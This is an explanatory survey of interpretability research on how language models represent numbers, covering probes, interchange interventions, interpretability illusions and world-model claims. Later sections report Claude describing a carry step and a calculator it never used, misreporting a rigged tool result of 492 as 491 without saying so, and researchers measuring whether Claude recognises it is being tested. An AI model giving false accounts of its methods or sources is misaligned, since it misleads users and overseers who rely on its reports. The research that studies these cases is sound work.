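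To help separate the two explanations, a researcher could build a direction for each number from average activations, without using the lens, and swap these directions instead. If a single direction for "seven" redirected the answers to all four questions, the model would have a shared form of the number that the lens misses. If each question needed its own direction, that would favour separate, specialised calculations.

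### Four accounts of a price check

Often the researcher doesn't know which number to look for. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used interventions to choose between four accounts of how a model solves a problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for its variables in the activations.

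They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Meta's LLaMA. The model received two price limits and an amount, and had to say yes only if the amount lay between the limits. It was right 85% of the time. All four accounts would give the correct answer every time, so the model's ordinary answers couldn't tell them apart:

- **Left boundary.** The model first works out whether the amount is above the lower limit, and checks the upper limit later.
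- **Left and right boundary.** It works out both comparisons separately and then combines them.
- **Midpoint distance.** It calculates the midpoint between the limits, and then checks whether the amount is close enough to it.
- **Bracket identity.** It stores the two limits together as one range and compares the amount with that.

The accounts differ on what should happen when researchers copy an intermediate value from another prompt into the main one. In an invented example, the main prompt has limits of $2 and $7 and an amount of $1, so the answer is no. The other prompt has limits of $3 and $8 and an amount of $5.

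On the left-boundary account, the main prompt's intermediate value is "not above the lower limit" and the other prompt's is "above the lower limit". Carrying the second value over to the main prompt should change the answer to yes, since $1 is also below $7. On the bracket account, the range from $3 to $8 is carried over instead, and the answer should stay no because the amount is still $1. On the midpoint account, the answer should also stay no, because $1 is $4.50 from the new midpoint of $5.50 and the allowed distance is $2.50.

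To run this test, the researchers have to know which part of the activation holds the intermediate value. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training. It looks for a rotation R of the activation such that some of the rotated coordinates carry the value, and then exchanges those coordinates:

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh + m ∘ Rh_other]

Here h is the activation from the main prompt and h_other is the activation from the other prompt. The list m has a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each one to keep, and ∘ multiplies lists entry by entry. Training adjusts R so that the model's answers after the exchange match the account's predictions. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to copy.

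The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the model gives the answer the account predicts. The table compares each account's best score with the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Account | Predicted answer in the invented case | Accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Yes | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Yes | 0.86 | 0.50 |
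| Midpoint distance | No | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | No | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary accounts did far better than the random baseline, and the other two only slightly better. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca compares the amount with each limit and stores the results as yes-or-no values. In the layers they tested, these values were present at about layer 10, a few tokens before the end of the prompt, and later reached the final token.

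The interventions are evidence against the midpoint account. A researcher might still take a linear probe's accuracy as evidence for it, but because a linear probe can add, it might recover the midpoint very accurately from activations that hold only the two limits.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the boundary accounts need only yes-or-no values, while the other two need a price or a pair of prices, which is harder to carry over. Wu and colleagues point out that their method could miss a value that the model stores in a highly non-linear way. They also tested only accounts they had thought of themselves. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against the midpoint than the high scores are for the boundary checks.

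A trained search can also succeed by forcing the right answers, even if the model doesn't use the number. The rotation in this study had 16.8 million adjustable values, enough to make this possible. Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which could not do the task. The search reached up to 69% accuracy, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. They could also find a part of the activation that made the random network write "dog" and "give" instead of yes and no.

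The result carried over to new conditions in Alpaca but not in the random network. The researchers trained a rotation for the left-boundary account on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then applied it to prompts with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 on the first pair and 0.95 on the second. For the account with both boundaries, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put unrelated text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. On the random network, accuracy dropped to zero in all of these checks.

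### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

An intervention can change the answer as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use the part of the activation that the researchers changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a tiny network turns an input number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second entry plus the third. For x = 21, the activation is (21, 0, 21) and the output is 21, which comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry also contains the number but has no effect on the output. The second entry is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but is always zero.

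A researcher looking for a direction that carries the number tries one that combines the first two entries equally. To change 21 to 42, the researcher copies the component along this direction from a run with x = 42. This adds 10.5 to each of the two entries, which gives (31.5, 10.5, 21). The output is 2 × 10.5 + 21 = 42, as predicted, but the third entry, the only one the network normally uses, still contains 21.

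The direction works because its first half detects the number and its second half moves the output. A search such as DAS is especially likely to find such directions, because training rewards it for producing the predicted answers. Makelov and colleagues also found such illusions in real language models, in tasks that involved completing a sentence with the right name and recalling facts. They don't reject the method altogether, and describe one case in which it found a direction the model really used.

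Their test removes the part of the direction that later components ignore. In the tiny network, that leaves only the second entry. Its value is zero in every run, so copying it changes nothing and the apparent success disappears. If the researcher had copied the third entry instead, the output would have changed to 42 through the network's normal route.

Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept as good. When a model spreads a quantity over many entries, part of the pattern may well have no effect on later components, and the test can then reject a sound explanation. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

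The tiny network shows that the problem can occur, and the reply does not refute this. The two sides disagree about how often it happens and how to recognise it. One practical check is whether the changed activation looks like one the model would produce by itself. In the example, the second entry is always zero in normal runs, so a value of 10.5 is a warning sign.

Changing a direction might move the output even if the model makes no use of that direction. The danger is smaller when researchers choose the direction without regard to its effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues took their six count directions from average activations, so the procedure did not favour directions that happened to move the line break. The danger is greater with the J-lens, which defines each direction by its average effect on what the model writes. But when researchers exchanged the lens directions for 21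 and 63, the model answered 133, the result of two further steps of arithmetic, which suggests that it used the number.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A linear rotation can miss a number that the model holds in a complicated form. A more flexible map might find it, but can also produce a misleading match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be any function.

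In the price check, if every prompt produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can match each activation to the midpoint for its prompt. To carry over a different midpoint, the map can supply an activation that makes the network write the predicted answer. The midpoint account would then score 100% because of the map, even if the network never used a midpoint. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, where flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on a task that the models couldn't do.

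Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the strongest possible probe had the same problem, and intervening on the model doesn't by itself solve it.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues argue that this restriction is an assumption about how models store information, which the experiment itself can't justify. For numbers, the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. The character count lies on a curve, but the curve fits into six linear directions, and replacing the activation's component in those directions moves the count along the curve. The same is true of a helix or a set of digit circles. A linear map can therefore carry over a number on a curve if it copies enough directions.

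Researchers still have to judge how many directions to allow. A result is more convincing if the map also works on new prompts, and if the same kind of map, given the same amount of training, fails on a network with random weights. Wu and colleagues' boundary checks passed both tests.

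## When does the number inside differ from the number the model states?

A model can track a number internally without stating it, as Claude does with its character count when it breaks lines. This isn't a failure, because nobody asked for the count. In the cases below, someone asked the model for a number, or where a number came from, and the answer didn't match what researchers found inside. The model's answer may be wrong, it may have misdescribed what it did, or the reading of its internal state may be wrong.

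### Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a large gap between what probes can read and what models answer. The researchers wrote 11,200 problems, each pairing an ordinary number with one in scientific notation, and kept 1,600 for testing. They showed one worked example to seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then asked which number in each pair was larger. The models were right 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would get 50%.

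Linear probes did far better. One kind read the size of each number from the activation at its last token. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3%, so half of the readings for 570 would fall between about 557 and 583. Another kind was a classifier that read only which number was larger, using the activation at the end of the question. It was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model.

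The classifier was doing more than comparing two size readings of that quality. The numbers 570 and 580 are only 1.8% apart, less than the typical error of a size reading. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing their size readings worked no better than chance. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better than this on close pairs, and the researchers presume that those models carry out the comparison internally. This is plausible but not certain, because a linear probe can do the subtraction itself, and one trained only to tell which number is larger may pick up small differences that a probe trained on sizes misses.

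The 2.3% figure also depends on the test material. The researchers say that such a small error is possible only because the probes are overfitted to very specific prompt formats. A probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary decimals. On numbers in real scientific papers, the median error rose to 19.06%, so half of the readings for 570 would fall outside 479 to 679. If a model writes 570 in such a text and the probe gives 480, the most likely explanation is an error in the probe's reading.

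The gap between the probes and the models' answers comes partly from unequal training, because the probe learned from 8,000 solved problems while the model saw only one. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on those 8,000 problems. All figures in the table are percentages of correct comparisons.

| Model | Answer after one example | Answer after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning plus the probe's loss | Probe on the original model |
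|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 | 96.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Average | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 |

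With equal training, the average gap shrinks from 39 points to 5, and Llama-3.1 does slightly better than its own probe.

At least two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, weren't answering the question. They almost always gave the second number, whatever the values. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama-2 switched to giving the first number every time. (The paper states that the correct answer originally came second in the example, but it comes first in the printed prompt.) A score of 50% from a model that copies a position is little evidence about whether it can state which number is larger.

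More examples helped every model, but even with five, the small models stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, answered 94% of all the problems correctly after one example and 75% to 85% of the close ones.

The researchers also tested whether making the comparison more readable improves the answers. They added the classifier's error, weighted by 0.02, to the fine-tuning loss, much as Dingeto's RECAP method does, and placed the classifier 90% of the way through the network. Average accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the gain over the base models, which was 37.5 points.) The change ranged from a gain of 11 points for one DeepSeek model to a small loss for Llama-3.1.

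The gain fits the idea that a better internal comparison produces better answers. But the classifier's target is also the correct answer to the question, so the added loss trains the model on the same task a second time. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't change the representations directly while the model was answering, which would have been a stronger test.

The evidence therefore shows that the model fails to answer, and in some cases failing to follow the prompt makes this worse. The small gap that remains after fine-tuning may arise because, as the researchers suggest, a quantity that becomes readable only in late layers arrives too late for the model to use. Across the seven models, those with more accurate probes in the first three layers also gave more accurate answers, but seven models are few for such a correlation. A probe that does part of the comparison itself would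 also explain a gap of 5 points.

### A wrong sum and a probe with the right digit

In Sun and colleagues' experiments on three-digit addition, probes could often read the correct first digit when Gemma 2 2B wrote a different one. The researchers used this to build five versions of an error detector. The simplest runs two probes on the activation at the equals sign, one for the digit the model is about to write and one for the correct digit, and flags an error if they disagree. Another is a small network trained directly on whether the model's digit is right. Most versions exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers, and some came close to 95%, on a test set in which about half of the answers were wrong.

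Such a detector would do less well in ordinary use, because Gemma rarely gets these sums wrong. In a run of 319,972 additions, Gemma made 3,329 errors, or about 1%. Suppose a detector classifies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly. Among 10,000 sums, it would flag 99 of the 104 errors but also 495 of the 9,896 correct answers, so only one flag in six would point to a real error.

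It is also unclear how much of the detector's success comes from the difference between the internal number and the stated one. Nearly all of Gemma's errors were in the hundreds digit. According to Wen and colleagues' account of addition, errors cluster in sums where the model's estimate of a carry is close to a whole number. A detector could learn to flag those sums without finding the correct answer in the activation. Sun and colleagues balanced their data by digit and mixed right and wrong answers, but they did not match them for difficulty. Pairing each wrong sum with a correct one whose carry estimate was equally close to a whole number would show whether the detector recognises errors or only hard sums.

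The detectors did work on longer reasoning. Sun and colleagues took word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, kept those that needed only addition, and replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones. In one problem, Sarah has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of different flours. The total is 2,645, but Gemma answered 2,745. Gemma had to write each step as an equation, and detectors trained only on bare sums were applied at the equals signs. They were right about 85% of the time, nearly as often as detectors trained on the word problems themselves. When Gemma wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector was right 72% of the time.

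Sun and colleagues then had Gemma redo the steps that a detector had flagged. Of 685 steps, the detector had flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. After each flagged step, they inserted a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and the start of the same equation, which Gemma completed again.

| Tone of the message | Wrong steps corrected (of 178) | Right steps kept (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
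| Step looks suspicious | 21 | 22 |
| Step looks incorrect | 21 | 22 |
| Calculation is incorrect | 18 | 22 |
| Definitely wrong | 16 | 21 |
| Admits an error and promises to add step by step | 11 | 22 |

Even the best messages left 157 of the 178 errors in place. No correct steps were lost, but only 22 were tested, so the true loss rate could be as high as about 13%.

In these word problems, the better probes read the correct hundreds digit 80% to 90% of the time. About half of the steps were wrong, so the probes must have been right on at least 60% or so of the wrong ones. Yet the model repaired only 12% of the errors that the detector caught. If it had held a clean copy of the correct sum and just slipped in writing it, a second attempt should have succeeded more often. But the wrong answer was still in view during the second attempt and may have biased the model towards repeating it.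 Repeating the test with the wrong equation deleted would show how much that mattered.

The wrong answer is clearly the model's failure, but it is unclear whether the model had the right sum or only partial, noisy information that the probe refines, as Sun and colleagues think. They found similar results for subtraction, for operands of up to five digits and for Phi-3, a Microsoft model. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to one model, but these results don't settle whether the models had the right answers.

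### How Claude added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer to 36 + 59 and then described a method that researchers could not find in its calculation. Their evidence comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, build such a graph in three stages:

1. They replace the model's MLP components with a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder, which they have trained to approximate them. The result is a replacement model.
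2. They run the prompt and record which of the replacement's features are active. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that researchers label by looking at the inputs that set it off.
3. They trace how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

To label the features for addition, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active, with one operand on each axis. A feature for "the sum is near 92" is active in a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits is active at regular intervals.

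On the rough path for 36 + 59, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the two paths together give the exact answer without the model having to carry a 1.

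When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum. So the chat format had not made the model switch to the schoolbook method.

An experiment with a different kind of text supports the last-digit path's role in the graph. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding the volume number, which ends in 6, gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to work out last digits.

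The model got the sum right but described its method incorrectly. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the error to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add through a process that doesn't produce a description of the method. The explanation partly resembles the calculation, since the model did combine a 6 and a 9, but the carry was invented.

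The graph could be incomplete, though. It describes a replacement model that only approximates Claude, and Lindsey and colleagues found elsewhere that their graphs can miss steps that depend on where the model directs its attention. This graph may therefore leave out a carry that Claude used. The blurred carry that Wen and colleagues found in another model would also be hard to distinguish from a rough estimate of the sum.

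The model may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a way to check the answer, and the schoolbook method is a good reply to that. Asking whether the model had estimated the total or worked column by column would be less ambiguous. Researchers could also suppress the rough path and see whether the explanation changes along with the answer.

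Lindsey and colleagues also give examples in which Claude writes out its working before the answer. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched its graph, which shows it taking the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph suggests that it guessed. When a person had suggested an answer to a problem with the same cosine, Claude chose its steps to reach that answer. The same model can therefore write accurate working for one number and invented working for another, in the same style.

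### The tool returned 492 and Claude reported 491

The fourth case at first looked like a lie. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned, usually when the result was wrong or surprising. In one example from the system card, the safety report published with the model, a user asked the model to run a calculation with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the result was 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

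The model's instructions in this test were unusual. They described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately (Fraser-Taliente et al.).

An attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and then drew on both numbers when it reported the result. A feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output favoured the wrong answer, but a feature for "ends in 91" on the question more strongly favoured the right one. This explanation is simpler than an intent to mislead the user, a possibility raised when early analysis found internal features related to bugs and deception.

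As an invented example, suppose the stored answer adds 4 to the score for 491, the tool's output adds 3 to the score for 492, and everything else is equal. The softmax then gives 491 a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73%, and 492 the remaining 27%. Given the same information, the model would report the tool's number about one time in four, and a single transcript wouldn't show how close the two scores were.

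Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the same episode with their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in text. Its descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and went back to that number instead of using the tool's result. References to deception and an awareness of being incorrect also appeared, but only at the misreported answer, not in the tokens before it. The researchers conclude that the model registered the discrepancy and did not plan to deceive.

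The graph is valuable support here because such descriptions often get specific details wrong. Its features are for endings, so it confirms the last two digits. It also confirms the more important claim that the number came from the question. The activation oracle in the system card, which described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response" on the token after "491", is less of an independent check. It is probably the same tool as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders, or a closely related one, because it wrote free descriptions of activations instead of answering questions, and they say they used their autoencoders in the same audit.

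Anthropic also tried a test that needs no interpreter. It had the model continue the conversation as the user, and one continuation was "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" If the user couldn't see the tool's output, a real user would have had no particular reason to doubt the number, so the predicted doubt suggests that the discrepancy was still affecting the model. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the model predicts the same doubt after a report that matches the tool's output.

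Unlike in the other cases, the number inside matched the number stated. Claude had worked out 491 and wrote 491, the correct answer to the sum, but it made a false claim about where the number came from. A checker who compared only the reading, the stated number and the true answer would find no error.

The error is therefore in the model's report about the tool, and the interpreters seem to have read the situation correctly. A rival explanation is that the model intended to mislead. The timing of the deception features is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, because an interpreter can miss something the model represents, as the lens missed the character count. The later features don't establish intent either, since a model that has just written a false statement could represent it as false without having planned it. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature on the question would test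 the simpler explanation further. If the model then reported 492, the stored answer would be enough to explain the false report.

### When models follow the tool instead

Claude preferred its own number in this episode, but *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in smaller models. The researchers first asked each model 542 factual questions, on topics such as people, places and dates, without any tool. They then repeated the questions with a tool result they knew to be right or wrong. When a model's own answer was correct and the tool's was wrong, the four instruction-tuned models kept their own answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, the models repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases.

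Training the models to choose better between their own answers and the tool's was difficult. After fine-tuning on examples of the right choice, Mistral-7B kept its own correct answers in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct tool result in 57.9% of cases, down from 86.0%. Much of the effect of training seems to have been that the model rejected the tool's results more often, whether or not they were correct.

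The questions in that study were about facts, and a model may treat a sum differently because it can work out the answer itself. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that models solving mathematics problems sometimes stick to their own reasoning even when the tool is right. This accounted for at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets. The figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often models ignore a correct tool.

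A model's written answer often can't show which source the model used. If the tool in Anthropic's test had returned 491, Claude's reply would have looked the same whether it had copied the tool's result or its own. A reading of 491 taken before the tool call shows that Claude had its own answer available, but not that it reported that answer. The reply could show which number Claude reported only because the rigged tool returned a different one.

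## Can a reading be taken as the model's own estimate or degree of belief?

People also ask language models for numbers that aren't in the prompt and can't be found by a simple calculation, such as next month's sales, the latitude of a town or the chance that a claim is true. A researcher who trains a probe on such a quantity has to decide whether it should predict the true value or the value the model would give.

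The choice matters because a probe trained on true values learns to correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model underestimates the population of every town by half, and its activations linearly encode the base-2 logarithm of each estimate. Halving a number lowers its base-2 logarithm by 1, so a linear probe trained on the true populations only has to add 1 to the encoded value to get every town right. For a town of 60,000 people, the probe would give 60,000, even though the model's own estimate, and the number it would write, is 30,000.

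### Forecasts checked against the model's own samples

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, avoided this problem by training probes on numbers sampled from the same model. They gave Llama-2-7B a comma-separated series of numbers and sampled the next number 100 times. They trained the probes to predict the mean and median of these samples, as well as the greedy answer, which is the number the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token.

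The probes received the last eight layers' activations at the last comma. Llama-2 writes one digit per token, so at that point its output does not yet determine how long the number will be.

The series came in four scales, the smallest running from −1 to 1 and the largest from −10,000 to 10,000. An ordinary probe trained on squared errors would concentrate on the large numbers, because an error of 1% on 9,000 costs far more than missing 0.5 entirely. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split each number y into an exponent m and a value v:

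y = v × 10ᵐ, where m = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋

For 347, the exponent m is 2 and the value v is 3.47. One small neural network gives a probability for each exponent, and another estimates v for each exponent. The reading is the average of the numbers these give for the three most probable exponents, weighted by their probabilities. If the probe gives 347 a probability of 90% and 98 a probability of 10%, the reading is 0.9 × 347 + 0.1 × 98, or about 322.

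The probe picked the right exponent more than 90% of the time. Much of this success can be explained by the prompt, since a series in the thousands usually continues in the thousands. Series between −1 and 1 are a harder test. The table shows the mean squared error of the probe and of two simple guesses.

| Target | Probe | Average of the series | Last number in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the samples | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
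| Greedy answer | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.109 |

The probe's typical error, the square root of these figures, is about 0.08 for the mean and 0.12 for the greedy answer. The probe is clearly more accurate than the simple guesses, but it recovers little beyond the first decimal place.

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer is harder to recover because it results from writing one digit at a time and is not a direct function of the whole range of possible forecasts. For example, suppose a model's forecasts lie between 20 and 49, and the first digit has a 34% chance of being 2, a 33% chance of being 3 and a 33% chance of being 4. The greedy answer starts with 2. If one percentage point moves from 2 to 4, it starts with 4 and jumps by about 20, while the mean rises by only 0.2. The simple guesses also did worse on the greedy answer, so part of the difficulty comes from the target itself.

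A second set of probes predicted how widely the forecasts vary by estimating quantiles, the values below which a given share of the samples falls. For the 95% quantile, the training loss penalizes a reading that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when 5% of the samples lie above the reading. The interval between the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles should contain 90% of the model's samples, and it contained between 90.5% and 91.3%, depending on the scale.

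These readings describe the model's forecasts, which can be wrong about the series. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's squared error was 0.006 when compared with the model's mean forecast and 0.056 when compared with the actual next number. The model's mean forecast was off from the actual next number by almost the same amount as the probe.

This result is consistent with the probe reading the model's forecast, including its errors. But some of the distance to the true value is noise that nobody could predict, so a probe that made its own forecast from the numbers in the prompt might also come close to the model's mean. Training the same probe on the raw series, without activations, would show how close such a forecast comes.

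The spread of the samples also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often improbable tokens are chosen. Lowering the temperature narrows the forecasts but does not change the activations at the last comma, so a probe fitted at one temperature would give intervals that are too wide at a lower one. The size of "the model's own uncertainty" is therefore defined only for a given way of sampling.

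### Places and dates of death

Researchers have usually trained probes for places and dates to predict the true values. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each name. In the largest model, the probes' R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.91 for coordinates and 0.84 for the year of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. They concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

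They also pointed out a simpler possibility, that a model might store only which country a place is in. The probe, which sees true coordinates during training, could then learn where each country lies and put every place in the middle of its country, in which case the map would be in the probe and not in the model.

To test whether the model represents location itself, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose readings landed closer to its true location than its own reading did, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-7B, leaving out a place's country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.17. The readings tended to lie in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself. They also intervened on single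 neurons whose activation follows location or date.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this requires a language model. Static word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging these vectors over the words in a name predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and a person's year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Fixed vectors can carry geography indirectly. For example, the names of places further east have vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred".

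The table compares four sets of vectors on the same places and people. The second row uses a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so it is clear, for example, which Paris is meant.

| Vectors | R² for latitude | Median error, places | R² for year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
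| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Barenholtz finds that Llama's advantage comes mostly from getting the country or century right. Predicting each place's location from its country alone, using the average position of that country's places, would give an R² of 0.96. Knowing only the century of death would give almost 1.00. None of the vectors put people from the same century in a meaningful order.

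Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates, which is true of R², but Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors. Llama's activations also contain more detail than the main probe read from them. Within countries, that probe's readings correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that linearly identified the country, a new probe on what remained reached 0.55. The first probe had evidently fitted the large differences between countries at the expense of the small ones within them.

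The comparison weakens the case for a map inside the model, but it doesn't show what Llama would answer if asked for a town's latitude. A researcher could sample its answers, as Piskorz and colleagues did with forecasts, and concentrate on the towns it gets wrong. If the model puts a town at 45 degrees north when the true latitude is 52, a reading of the model's estimate should be 45, but training on true coordinates pushes the probe towards 52.

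### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

With physical quantities, the number that a researcher looks for may play no part in the model's calculation, however accurate the model's output is. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, those positions follow from the force between planet and sun:

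F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the model had learned this law, the researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. It then predicted the remaining forces poorly.

They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which omits distance and varies by less than a factor of two. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

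This test measures how a model extrapolates from a little new data, not what its activations contain. Vafa and colleagues chose it because many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe can't show which of them the model uses. Their result is strong evidence that the model doesn't apply Newton's law to new tasks, but weaker evidence that nobody could decode a force from its activations.

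*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model lacked even a good linear map of positions. The model splits each coordinate, which ranges from −50 to 50 times the Earth–Sun distance, into 7,000 separate tokens. A linear probe on the vectors for these tokens reached an R² of 0.86. Over this range, that means a typical error of about 11 Earth–Sun distances, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

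They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could use. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes for the force and for the shape of the orbit's ellipse.

| Positions the model can see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model with a long view fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did, while the model with a short view computes forces. On this account, the force is readable at 0.9 in a model that doesn't use it. A standard approximation suggests how that could happen. For a short time step Δt, the force per unit of mass is

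a ≈ (r_next − 2r_now + r_previous) / Δt²

where the three r's are successive positions. The right-hand side only adds, subtracts and rescales positions, which a linear probe can do. If the activation holds the last two positions and a prediction of the next, the probe can compute the force from them, however the model arrived at its prediction.

Because of the same approximation, the 0.999 score could also come partly from the probe. But a model that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something equivalent to the force. To test whether the model uses the number that the probe reads, researchers could increase that number in the activation and see whether the planet's predicted path bends more sharply towards the sun.

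### What a reading of 20% would mean

Nobody can observe a model's degree of belief directly, so a percentage read as a degree of belief is harder to check than a forecast. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 took a conversation for a test (evaluation awareness). In each conversation, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each. If a grader found such signs in any description, they counted the conversation as showing evaluation awareness.

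They checked this measure by changing how likely the model should be to suspect a test:

- **Tests and ordinary use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. Among 50 conversations from ordinary use of a coding tool, it flagged two (4%), and both were about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers derived a direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding it to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
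- **Realistic rewrites.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The measure moved as expected every time, but the manipulations changed other things besides the suspected belief. Steering puts the idea of a test into the activations, so it shows that the autoencoder can detect that idea, but not that the idea would be there without steering. A rewrite removes the exam format from the text, so the measure would move even if the autoencoder only recognised test-like text. Some of the descriptions mentioned the format, as in "Consistent with swebench task format".

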